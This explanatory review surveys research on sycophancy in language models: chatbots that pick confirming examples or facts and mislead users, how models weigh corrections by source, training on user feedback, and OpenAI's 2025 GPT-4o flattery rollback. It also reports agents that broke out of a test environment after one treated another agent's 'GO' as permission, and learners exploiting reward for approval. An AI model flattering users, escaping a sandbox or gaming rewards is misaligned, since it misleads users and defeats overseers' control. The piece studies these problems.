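An assistant that gives in about the bridge may then look for facts that support 1934. Even if each fact is true, the user could end up more misled than before. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied this effect with a puzzle in which people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers.

All 557 participants started with the numbers 2-4-6. They guessed the rule behind the numbers, rated how likely their guess was to be right, and received another set of numbers from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. After three rounds, the researchers checked whether participants had found the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. The chatbot chose its examples differently for different groups.

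| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People were five times as likely to find the rule when given random examples as when using the ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot left people slightly more confident and almost always wrong. Another group, whose chatbot was instructed to make them feel clever, found the rule 11.8% of the time.

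The mistake comes from assuming that the examples are a fair sample. Suppose somebody guesses "even numbers going up in twos" and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. There are 120 rising sets of three even numbers up to 20, and only 8 of them go up in twos. If the chatbot had picked at random from the sets that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 would be 15 times as likely under the narrow rule as under "any rising even numbers". A person who first thought the two rules equally likely would then be 94% sure of the narrow one, and over 99% sure after another such example. But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because the person had guessed "going up in twos", it would have offered the same numbers under either rule, so they are no evidence for one over the other.

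Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Suppose a user states each hypothesis as often as they believe it, and the chatbot draws its next example from whichever hypothesis the user stated. Then the user's average belief in any hypothesis h after seeing the example d₁ is the same as before:

E[P(h | d₀, d₁)] = P(h | d₀)

where d₀ is what the user already knew. The examples turn up exactly as often as the user's existing beliefs predict, so on average they teach nothing. Each individual still becomes surer of something as the chatbot keeps supplying examples that fit the same guess. With examples drawn from the truth, the user would instead converge on the right answer.

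The fivefold difference comes from a comparison the researchers hadn't planned, though it is too large to be due to chance. More people in the random group dropped out before giving a final rating. Nobody had much at stake in the puzzle, so we can't tell from it how strong the effect would be for beliefs that people care about.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated much longer conversations. Their user reasons perfectly but trusts the chatbot to be impartial. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, and the chatbot sees two facts and reports one. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer. An impartial chatbot picks one of the facts at random, while a sycophantic one says whatever best supports the user's latest opinion, making it up if necessary.

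Each report changes the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so a user who starts at even odds needs 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones to become 99% sure of something false. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations with one that was always sycophantic, because users tended to become convinced of whichever opinion they stated first. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% of rounds caused reliably more of these failures than an impartial one.

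Banning false statements helped but did not solve the problem. When the user leans towards a false belief, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one of the two true facts supports it. A sycophantic chatbot can always report that fact, whereas one that chose at random would report a supporting fact only 40% of the time. The user assumes the chatbot picked each fact at random, and so gives it too much weight.

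Warning users helped more. When simulated users knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how often it was, at most one or two percent became sure of the falsehood. But moderately sycophantic chatbots still misled more of these users than impartial ones did. Sycophantic chatbots that told the truth misled them more effectively than those that lied, apparently because selected facts are harder to recognise as flattery.

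Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. That limit holds only if the user learns everything from the chatbot, and a real user can also read the plaque.

### Do people notice?

None of these simulations measures whether users feel flattered. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise the research in general for this omission. Sycophancy is behaviour meant to win somebody's approval, yet none of the studies they reviewed explicitly measured how people perceive it. Researchers instead gave the model a description of the user, asked it "Are you sure?", planted misleading words or pictures, or had another model grade the replies. Batzner and colleagues point out that such tests may detect ordinary unreliability or useful personalisation. They recommend a term such as "agreeableness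 bias" for work that doesn't measure perception.

The objection holds for claims about flattery. In Lee's test, OLMo-2 opened 80% of its long MMLU replies by conceding to the user but abandoned only 20% of its right answers. Only people can say whether those openings come across as polite or fawning. The objection is weaker when sycophancy means giving a user's view more weight than its evidence deserves, because researchers can check that without asking people how the reply felt. Users may also be poor judges of this kind of sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

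A model can hold its ground without the user realising it. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. English and German speakers reliably changed their minds only when the reply explicitly called the statement wrong, not when it hinted or hedged. Chinese speakers reliably did so only when the reply affirmed the statement first and then questioned it indirectly. Even after an explicit correction, English speakers rated the false statements as inaccurate only 47% of the time, compared with 29% after an indirect one. The replies averaged about 47 lines, and the disagreement took up two or three of them.

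## Do language models weigh who is correcting them, and why?

If an assistant gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, it should take the correction "it was 1934" more seriously from a local historian than from someone who half remembers a school trip. The person's reasons matter too, because a helpful teacher, a salesman and somebody thinking aloud can all say the same thing. Four-year-olds take account of how often people have been right. Language models do something similar when a prompt describes the source, but there is much weaker evidence that they infer why somebody is correcting them.

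### One wrong answer from several sources

Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice exam questions that each model answered correctly on its own. They then added a sentence supporting a wrong answer, choosing the wrong option that another model rated most plausible. They kept that answer the same but varied its source, attributing it to the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook or several independent experts. In one version, the model called a lookup tool, which returned the wrong answer.

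Every kind of source led the models to change some answers. Credible sources did so far more often than the user, who had more influence than a third party with no credentials. When the researchers described a source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, the models adopted its answer more often as that figure rose.

The lookup tool was among the most influential sources. But most models shifted toward an answer nearly as much when the user only said that a tool had returned it. A user who types "the county database gives 1934" therefore has much of the database's influence, whether or not they looked anything up.

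In another test, a professor and the user backed different wrong answers in the same prompt. The researchers also swapped which of them backed which answer, in case one answer was more tempting. When the models abandoned their own answer for one of these, they chose the professor's more often than the user's, in many cases by a wide margin.

These results show that the models rank sources sensibly, but not that they give each one the right weight. Every switch in the test led to a wrong answer, yet some switches were reasonable given the information the model had. If a model assigns a 90% probability to its answer and a source that is right 90% of the time disagrees, the two answers are about equally likely. A model fails more clearly when it gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else and offers no support for it.

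Some of the effect may not depend on the source. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models with the sentence "One of the listed options is B," which endorses no answer. This sentence had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B. Naming an option makes a model more likely to choose it, so a fair measure of a professor's influence has to subtract the effect of the mention.

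Models don't always give extra weight to users, either. The four small models that Ma and colleagues tested corrected 54% to 64% of their mistakes after reading a reference note. When the same note appeared as the user's own claim, beginning "I think", they corrected only 40% to 56%. If the models simply favored whatever the user said, they would have corrected more mistakes in the second case. But "I think" also makes a statement sound less certain, which may explain part of the drop.

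### When the user can't see the answer

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that models learn to seek approval. People tend to rate a response more highly when it agrees with them, so preference training rewards agreement even when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues instead emphasize how models revise their answers. A useful model has to do this in light of new information, but in their view it becomes sycophantic when it gives a user's bare assertion too much weight.

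The experiment compared the two explanations by varying who would see the model's answer. In one version, the model was told that the user would see its answer and might respond. In the other, only an independent grader would see it. In both, the model was told that its score depended only on factual correctness. If the model agrees because the user is watching, it should agree less when only the grader will see its answer.

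The user's wrong suggestion raised the rate of wrong answers by a similar amount in both versions. To check whether the models had ignored the information about the audience, the researchers asked them who would receive the reply. They also had the models choose between two options in a game for points. One option gave 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while the other always gave 0.4, so the better choice depended on the audience. The checks showed that the models understood who the audience was and could use that information when it mattered.

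This is good evidence that the models weren't tailoring these answers to whoever would read them. It is weaker evidence of how they came to defer to users, because training that rewards agreement could produce a habit that persists when no user is present. The approval account is partly about a model's training, and the private grader can't test that part.

Yao and colleagues looked at training directly. They compared 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from *base models*, which have learned only to predict text, to the finished assistants. They measured how far ahead a model's own answer was of the suggested one, in log odds, and how much of that lead a suggestion removed:

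push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, a lead of ln(60/20) ≈ 1.1. A push of 2 makes it switch. If further training changes those probabilities to 99% and 0.5%, the lead is about 5.3, and the same push leaves the answer unchanged. The trained model looks more resistant, although the suggestion has the same influence on both models.

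Base models already ranked sources much as the assistants built from them did. For instance, they gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". In 196 of 200 such comparisons, a base model and its finished version went in the same direction. Models therefore seem to learn to weigh a claim by its source while learning to predict text, before anybody has rated a response. Further training made them firmer, multiplying their leads by roughly two to twenty.

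The tendency to give in during a conversation seems to develop later in training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers and almost never gave up their firmest ones. The finished assistants gave up more than half of the answers they held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user suggested a different answer instead, most of the assistants gave up their firmest answers almost as readily as their weakest. The finished version of OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers.

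That doesn't look like weighing evidence, because the same evidence should change a weak belief more easily than a strong one. Qwen2.5 was the exception among the finished assistants, changing nearly all of its weakest answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

Both explanations of sycophancy therefore seem partly right. Over-updating better explains what happens when a claim arrives with the question, while something in later training teaches models to comply when a user objects. Preference training can't be the only cause of that compliance, because the models already gave in after *supervised fine-tuning*, an earlier stage in which they learn from example answers. Preference training then reduced the problem in one family of models, Tülu 3, and increased it in another, OLMo 2. Yao and colleagues recorded only which answer letter the models chose and gave them no room to reason,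 so the pattern may differ in current assistants that think before replying.

### Stubborn or discerning?

A developer who wants a less sycophantic model could make it better at distinguishing good reasons to change an answer from bad ones, or just make it change its answers less often. A test that counts only how often the model gives in to users wouldn't show which change the developer made.

Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted an answer when it came from the user and when it came from a source described as trustworthy. In half the questions, the model was right at first and the suggestion was wrong, and in the other half it was the reverse.

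| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A model that weighed its sources well would have a low figure in the first column and a high one in the second. Opus 5 does much better than Sonnet 5 in the first column, but it was only six points more likely to follow a credible source than a user's unsupported opinion, so it missed many corrections it should have accepted. Sonnet 5 distinguished more between the two, but it followed the user's unsupported opinion most of the time.

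The difference between the two models could come from firmness, since a model with large leads resists correction from everybody. Shapira and colleagues therefore also compared each model with itself, adding system prompts (standing instructions given before the conversation) designed to reduce sycophancy. The prompts mentioned only the user, but the models also became less willing to follow credible sources. Prompts that reduced sycophancy more also tended to reduce this willingness more, with a correlation of 0.87 for the commercial models. For two open models, the researchers also tried steering (altering a model's internal activity while it answers), and the correlation was 0.90.

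Training has similar side effects. After Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to resist pressure, it accepted fewer useful corrections, and the same happened with two of their other models. All three gave in less on all four sets of questions, but on three of the four sets they also made less use of evidence in at least one of its two wordings. Qwen3 already resisted pressure well, and the training made it give in more on all four sets. Training a model only to use evidence could cause the opposite problem. On a set of maths questions, Llama 3.1 trained this way corrected 15 percentage points more of its mistakes after the reference note, but gave up 12 points more of its right answers under pressure.

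Training on both skills together improved both in nine of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but not in the other seven. A developer therefore doesn't always have to choose between them, but has to measure both to find out. *SycoBench-600* measures both with 600 multiple-choice questions. They test how well a model resists doubt, authority and wrong suggestions, and how well it accepts correct suggestions while rejecting incorrect ones. Seven widely used assistants varied substantially on both measures.

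### Removing a thousand weights

The two kinds of updating may be hard to separate because they rely on the same parts of the model. Shapira and colleagues tested this by removing some of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used these models because the experiment needs direct access to the weights.

For each model, they collected 512 examples in which a user's suggestion or doubt had made it abandon a correct answer. They then estimated how much each weight contributed. If ℓ is the model's loss on a response, which is higher the less probable the model finds that response, then setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by about

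−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

where ∂ℓ/∂w is how fast the loss changes as w changes. A large positive value means that removing the weight should make the sycophantic response less likely. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for answering ordinary questions and following instructions. Of the rest, they set the 1,000 with the highest scores to zero, about one in ten million.

The models then gave in to users less often. This held for new questions, new wordings and forms of pressure that hadn't been used to choose the weights, such as "I really want the answer to be B." Scores on general tests of reading, knowledge and coding stayed close to their original levels. The models could also still learn the meaning of made-up labels from a few examples, so they hadn't lost the general ability to use information in the prompt.

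But they also became less responsive to experts, textbooks and tools, even when these would have corrected a mistake. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of models following credible sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. That overlap is substantial, since chance would produce almost none, but it is well below the 70% to 85% the researchers found when they repeated the original selection with fresh examples of sycophancy.

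The experiment shows that the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights, but it doesn't show that they are inseparable. The protected examples didn't include any useful corrections from outside sources, so nothing in the procedure favoured weights that affect only sycophancy. The formula also scores each weight separately, so it can miss the effects of removing many together. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the same weights support other kinds of sycophancy, such as excessive praise for a user's work.

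Ma and colleagues used a different method and found overlap between giving in to pressure and using evidence. On one set of questions, they identified the 50 neurons most involved in each. Depending on the model, 32 to 45 neurons were on both lists. The average change in the model's internal activity also pointed in a similar direction in the two cases. Both comparisons probably overstate the connection, because the researchers measured each change against a model that had received no second message. Some of the overlap may come from receiving any second message at all.

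Ma and colleagues then tried to separate the two directions by subtracting from each the part it shared with the other, and steered the models with what was left. They counted an attempt as selective if the model gave in no more often than before and made better use of evidence in both wordings. The number of selective attempts rose overall from five to ten out of 36, but for Llama 3.1 it fell from two to one, and the best result for Gemma 3 came from steering without the subtraction.

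The study's definition of rational updating also doesn't require a model to tell good evidence from bad. The notes always supported the correct answer, so a model that believed every note would have got a perfect score for its use of evidence.

### Advice and spying

A user's correction can be a deliberate message or a by-product of something else. The closest test of whether models treat these differently is an estimation game in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), adapted from a psychology experiment with people. Two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more there are of one colour than of the other. The second player's pictures have the same answers but are harder. After guessing, the second player sees a number from the first and can revise the guess. The number is either advice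 that the first player chose to give or the first player's real answer, which the second player "spied".

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long since replaced, took each role. In the second role, they moved further towards a spied answer than towards advice, as people do, and further when the players shared a reward than when they competed for one. This makes sense because a rival might give misleading advice but has no reason to write down a false answer in private. But when the models reasoned before replying, they moved much further in every condition, covering more than 60% of the distance in three cases out of four. People moved about 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards spied answers.

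The models therefore distinguished deliberate communication from information picked up by accident, but they didn't have to work out which was which, because the researchers had labelled the number as "advice" or "spied". A learner who expects a helpful teacher concludes more from a deliberate example than from an accidental one. The models in the dot game reacted in the opposite way, becoming more suspicious when they knew that somebody was trying to influence them.

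Wu and colleagues next varied the speaker's motives. Their standard was a model of a speaker who cares partly about the listener and partly about personal gain:

joint reward = λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

Here λ is benevolence, from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for an altruistic one. The speaker tends to recommend whatever brings a higher joint reward, and the listener reasons backwards from the recommendation. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good for the buyer (worth 1) or bad (worth −1), and a sale may earn the speaker a commission worth 1. With a moderately consistent speaker, the listener should end up this confident that a recommended product is good. (The rewards are invented.)

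| Speaker | No commission | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Friend (λ = 0.8) | 83% | 79% |
| Stranger (λ = 0.2) | 60% | 53% |

The commission makes the stranger's advice almost worthless but does little damage to the friend's.

The researchers gave ten models recommendations about finance, property and medicine from four characters with four levels of incentive. They asked the models separately how trustworthy each character was, how attractive each incentive was, and how good the recommended option seemed. GPT-4o's judgements of the options correlated at 0.91 with what the formula predicted from the model's own views of the characters and incentives. The correlation was lower for models trained to reason at length, at 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

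The models did much worse on real advertising. The researchers took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three models about the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the value of the deal to the channel. The correlations ranged from about zero to 0.19. Asking the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the highest figure to 0.31. The fit was generally better for short segments than for long ones, so the extra detail in long ones may have obscured the motive. The models may also have used clues that the formula leaves out, such as whether the presenter seemed to know the product, in which case a low correlation wouldn't always mean bad judgement.

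### Knowing that advice is bad and following it anyway

More recent models have the same difficulty when they act as agents. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that July in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment. One agent had reasoned that it should not cause unauthorised harm to real systems. When another agent wrote "GO" on their shared message board, the first ran the code, treating the message as though it came from somebody entitled to give permission.

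In the experiments, six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had to find a safe download, avoid a scam listing or choose a secure code change. GPT-5 acted as an adviser that had the right answer and gave advice meant either to help or to mislead. Without advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and misleading advice lowered it to about 31%.

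When asked, the agents could often tell good advice from bad. On a scale from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), they rated the bad adviser's recommended actions −0.47 on average and the good adviser's 0.54. But they didn't reliably use this judgment when deciding what to do.

Robinson and colleagues first tried to remedy this with a warning that the advice might be manipulative. They also tried a program that has the model choose an action without seeing the advice, rate the adviser's action separately, and keep a running estimate of how helpful the adviser is. The success rates below are calculated from the average changes they report.

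| | Bad advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Separate rating | 67% | 74% |

With the separate rating, agents did about as well as with no adviser, because of the formula the program uses to decide whether to follow advice. The program starts with an adviser helpfulness of 0.5 and, after one positive rating v, raises it to 0.5 + v²/4. It follows the advice over the agent's own choice only if this helpfulness exceeds the agent's usual success rate. For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, v has to be above 0.89, so in a task with a single decision the program would overrule advice with the average good rating of 0.54.

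Whether the safeguard helps therefore depends on how much of the advice the agent gets is bad. On these averages, an agent with no safeguard would do better than one with the separate rating if more than about 68% of the advice were good. Most users who correct an assistant are presumably trying to help, and a safeguard designed for scammers could make the assistant ignore their corrections.

### Has anyone tested for teaching?

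Among these studies, only *Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) claims to test whether models distinguish teaching from incidental exposure. Chen, Tang and colleagues describe a version of the dot game in which a student translator receives either a teacher's deliberate correction or a translation that the teacher revealed by accident. They report that models changed their answers less after the deliberate correction, and treat this as appropriate caution. But the correlations they report for ten models in a later experiment with language tutors are identical, to three decimal places, to those Wu and colleagues had reported for recommendations about finance, property and medicine. Separate experiments are very unlikely to produce thirty identical figures, so the paper's results are weak evidence.

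Even if the translation task's results were sound, it would have the same limitation as the original game, because the model received a label indicating whether the teacher meant to teach. The other studies vary how reliable a source is, what it stands to gain, or whether its advice is helpful. An honest expert can be reliable, have nothing to gain and give helpful advice without intending to teach. To show that a model infers teaching, an experiment would have to omit the label and place the same correction in different contexts. For example, one baker might say "No, grams" after mentioning that they had gone through the whole recipe, and another might say it while looking for a measuring cup. A model that recognised the difference should be more confident in the first case that the uncorrected oven temperature is right.

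## What happens when corrections become training data?

When a baker tells an assistant "No, grams," the assistant can ask what they meant, but a developer who later trains a model on that chat can't. The resulting model will also answer other users' questions.

### Three ways to train on a correction

The simplest way to turn corrections into training data is to use ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to favour responses that score well on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. A thumbs-down on a recipe counts against the whole response, so it doesn't show that the measurements in cups were the problem and the oven temperature was fine.

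Developers can also turn a correction into a pair of responses, one better than the other. A user's edit supplies both halves of the pair, but a complaint supplies only the worse half. In Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a team led from Meta had a language model write the other half. GPT-4o first picked out messages in which users asked again and gave some feedback. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, then used the feedback to rewrite the response, and a reward model discarded any rewrite that scored lower than the original. Finally, the researchers trained the small model to prefer the rewrites, using a formula for the probability that the user would prefer the new version:

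P(rewrite preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(g₁ − g₀)))

Here g₁ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the rewrite has become since training began, g₀ is the same for the original, and β scales the difference between them. Training adjusts the model to raise this probability. Both logarithms start at zero, so the probability starts at 50%. If training doubles the chance of the recipe in grams and halves the chance of the recipe in cups, and β is 1, the probability rises to 80%.

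The formula models the baker as having a hidden score for each recipe and usually preferring the one with the higher score. This is a literal reading, because nothing in the formula represents an attempt to teach. Jin and colleagues do add a summary of the user's past preferences to the prompt, which lets the model learn that this kind of user likes grams without concluding that everyone does.

The third way skips the rewriting. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model its own earlier response together with the user's next message, and calculate how the message changes the probability of each word:

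score of a word = log [P(word | conversation and next message) / P(word | conversation)]

Training makes words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. Given that complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so they get negative scores and training discourages them.

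Suppose, using invented probabilities, that "No, grams" lowers the chance of the word "cup" from 60% to 6%, a score of −2.3. If the model interprets the remark as a request for metric units throughout, the chance of Fahrenheit might also fall, from 70% to 35%, a score of −0.7, and training would then discourage Fahrenheit too. The method therefore trains into the model whatever interpretation of the remark it already had.

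The three methods treat the oven temperature, which the baker never mentioned, differently:

| Training signal | Effect on the oven temperature |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | Becomes less likely along with the rest of the recipe |
| Original paired with a version in grams | Almost none, if both versions give the same temperature |
| The user's next message | Depends on what the model thinks "No, grams" meant |

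### Praise as a message

A learner trained on scores does more of whatever scores well, but people may not intend their praise and blame to work that way. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to walk home along a path without entering a garden. The yard was a grid of nine squares. The path took four steps, up the left side and along the top to the house, and the garden filled the other four squares. After each step, the trainer could respond with anything from a mild shock to a few treats.

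A dog could take a treat as a message that the step was correct, or as something to get more of. Suppose home is four steps away, and a trainer gives one treat for every step toward it and nothing for a step back. The day ends after ten steps or when the dog gets home. Going straight home earns four treats, but pacing back and forth three times first earns seven. Without the ten-step limit, the dog could keep collecting treats forever without going home.

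In the first experiment, 39 people each responded to 24 single moves by different dogs. The feedback from 36 of them would have let a dog earn a net reward by going in circles. On average, they even gave a net reward for a six-step loop through the garden. About two-fifths of the trainers rewarded any step onto the path, including steps in the wrong direction.

In a later experiment, 180 people trained on-screen dogs controlled by one of six learning programs. Two programs used the feedback to infer which steps the trainer considered correct, and the other four tried to maximise their reward. All six learned to stay on the path, but only the first two reliably learned to go into the house. Trainers didn't cut back on treats when a dog exploited them. The same pattern appeared when the dogs never moved at random, and when the learner was a child instead of a dog.

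Trainers did give smaller rewards after a dog had walked the route perfectly for seven days, and the six-step loop no longer reliably earned a net positive reward. Simulated trainers who gave a large reward for reaching the house and punished wrong moves could teach all six programs. The failure therefore came from a mismatch between how people gave feedback and how four of the programs used it.

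Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people interpret punishment as communication too. People expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one, as long as it conveys a message. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed two programs that, in simple tasks, treat feedback as a signal whose meaning depends on the trainer's teaching strategy.

A chat model rated on a single reply can't collect extra reward by going back and forth, as a learner on a path can. Ho and colleagues note that the two types of learner behave identically when the task is to choose one action. The danger is greater if a developer rewards a model over a whole conversation. For example, if users click thumbs-up whenever an assistant fixes a mistake, the assistant could earn more approval by making mistakes to fix. The dog experiments make this plausible but don't test it.

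### What users' messages contain

Chat logs hold far more corrections than praise. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, users tried again and gave feedback, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback. Satisfied users have presumably left by then, so a developer who samples long conversations will see mostly people who haven't yet got what they wanted.

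*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) counts messages that point out an error as negative feedback, along with rephrased requests and requests for more detail. A user who has just thought of something else to ask for may therefore appear to be correcting the model. The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand and tested GPT-4o mini on them. It found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Today's models would probably do better.

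Praise can also mislead. In conversations from LMSYS, a site where people compare models, Liu and colleagues found that many users who praised a response were encouraging the model to break its rules and continue with a harmful task. A developer who treats all praise as a sign of quality would reward the model for complying.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of complaints helps in training. GPT-4o mini wrote new answers to WildChat requests that had led to complaints, using either the request alone or both the request and the complaint. The researchers then trained two small models on each set of answers and tested them on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more detailed ones.

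| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.1 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Written from the request alone | 6.4 | 5.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Written with the complaint | 6.9 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on users' complaints improved the models' answers to short questions but worsened their answers to detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned to guess at unspoken wishes, which is a drawback when users have already said what they want. If they are right, the models over-infer because training paired requests with answers that satisfied later complaints, which taught the models to add things the next user never asked for.

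*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that the evaluation is at fault. The researchers had a model plant errors in answers, such as removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then revised the answers with and without feedback about the error. The researchers repeated the comparison with real complaints from chat logs. The table shows how often a revision dealt with the problem.

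| Problem and model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Planted error, Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaint, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaint, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

A stronger model then judged which revision was better. When only the revision made with feedback had addressed a real complaint, the judge preferred that revision in 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's. Studies that rely on such judges may therefore underestimate the value of users' complaints.

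The results for planted errors are more convincing because the feedback was correct by design. With real complaints, the test was whether a revision did what the user asked. Passing that test is easier for a model that has read the complaint, and it doesn't show that the user was right. A human reviewer also agreed only weakly with the automated verdicts on a sample of these cases.

Before testing the real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model remove those that didn't apply to other people. For instance, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan hasn't shown that all pasta recipes should be vegan. The model kept 47.9% of the complaints, and a human reviewer who checked a sample of its decisions agreed with 86% of them. A developer who skipped this step would apply about half of the corrections too widely.

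### How much models gain

Training on conversations improves models, but users' corrections account for only part of the gain. Jin and colleagues compared their models' replies with ChatGPT's original ones, using a model to judge which reply each user would prefer. Llama 3.1 8B won 32.5% of comparisons before training and 52.0% after training on rewrites guided by users' feedback. It won 46.3% after training on new answers written without that feedback, so about 14 of the 20 points gained didn't depend on what users had said.

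Without the reward model to filter out bad rewrites, the gain on the same kind of test was only 2.5 points. The method therefore relies on a model of other people's preferences to decide which corrections to use. Training on data from 1,268 users also worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten. In a separate test on maths and science questions, simulated users only pointed out which step of a solution was wrong, and training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy from 26.5% to 31.8%.

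Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, without rewrites or a reward model. Qwen3-8B improved by one to three points on all five main tests. Qwen3-4B gained eight points on a test of general helpfulness but lost about one point on hard maths and coding prompts. Training on randomly chosen conversations, rather than ones chosen for their feedback, gave smaller gains.

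The method largely ignores follow-up messages unrelated to the response. When a user asked for an email and then asked for 27 × 4, the scores for the email's words were close to zero. But Kleine Buening and colleagues sometimes found slightly positive scores after a change of subject. In those cases, the method treats the change as weak approval, although the user may just have given up on the earlier request.

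The method also adapts quickly to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a model trained on those exchanges beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. When people share one model, feedback from a few of them can change it for everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method doesn't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

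### The thumbs-up and the flatterer

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that this stage of training causes it. A standard source for this explanation is a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues, who found that sycophancy was widespread in five AI assistants.

The best-known case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

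In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Changing the weight given to users' ratings can reverse which response wins. In an invented example, an honest correction scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while an agreeable reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the correction wins by 0.80 to 0.58. If they make up 50%, the agreeable reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65.

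OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. A model that had learned to win thumbs-ups would probably do well on them, so the trial was a poor check for sycophancy. However, OpenAI changed several things at once, and its account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

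Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the same bias in three public collections of human judgements. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful response. In Chatbot Arena, website visitors voted between models. In Community Alignment, people from five countries made choices for a project on differing values. The table compares the responses people preferred with the alternatives.

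| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

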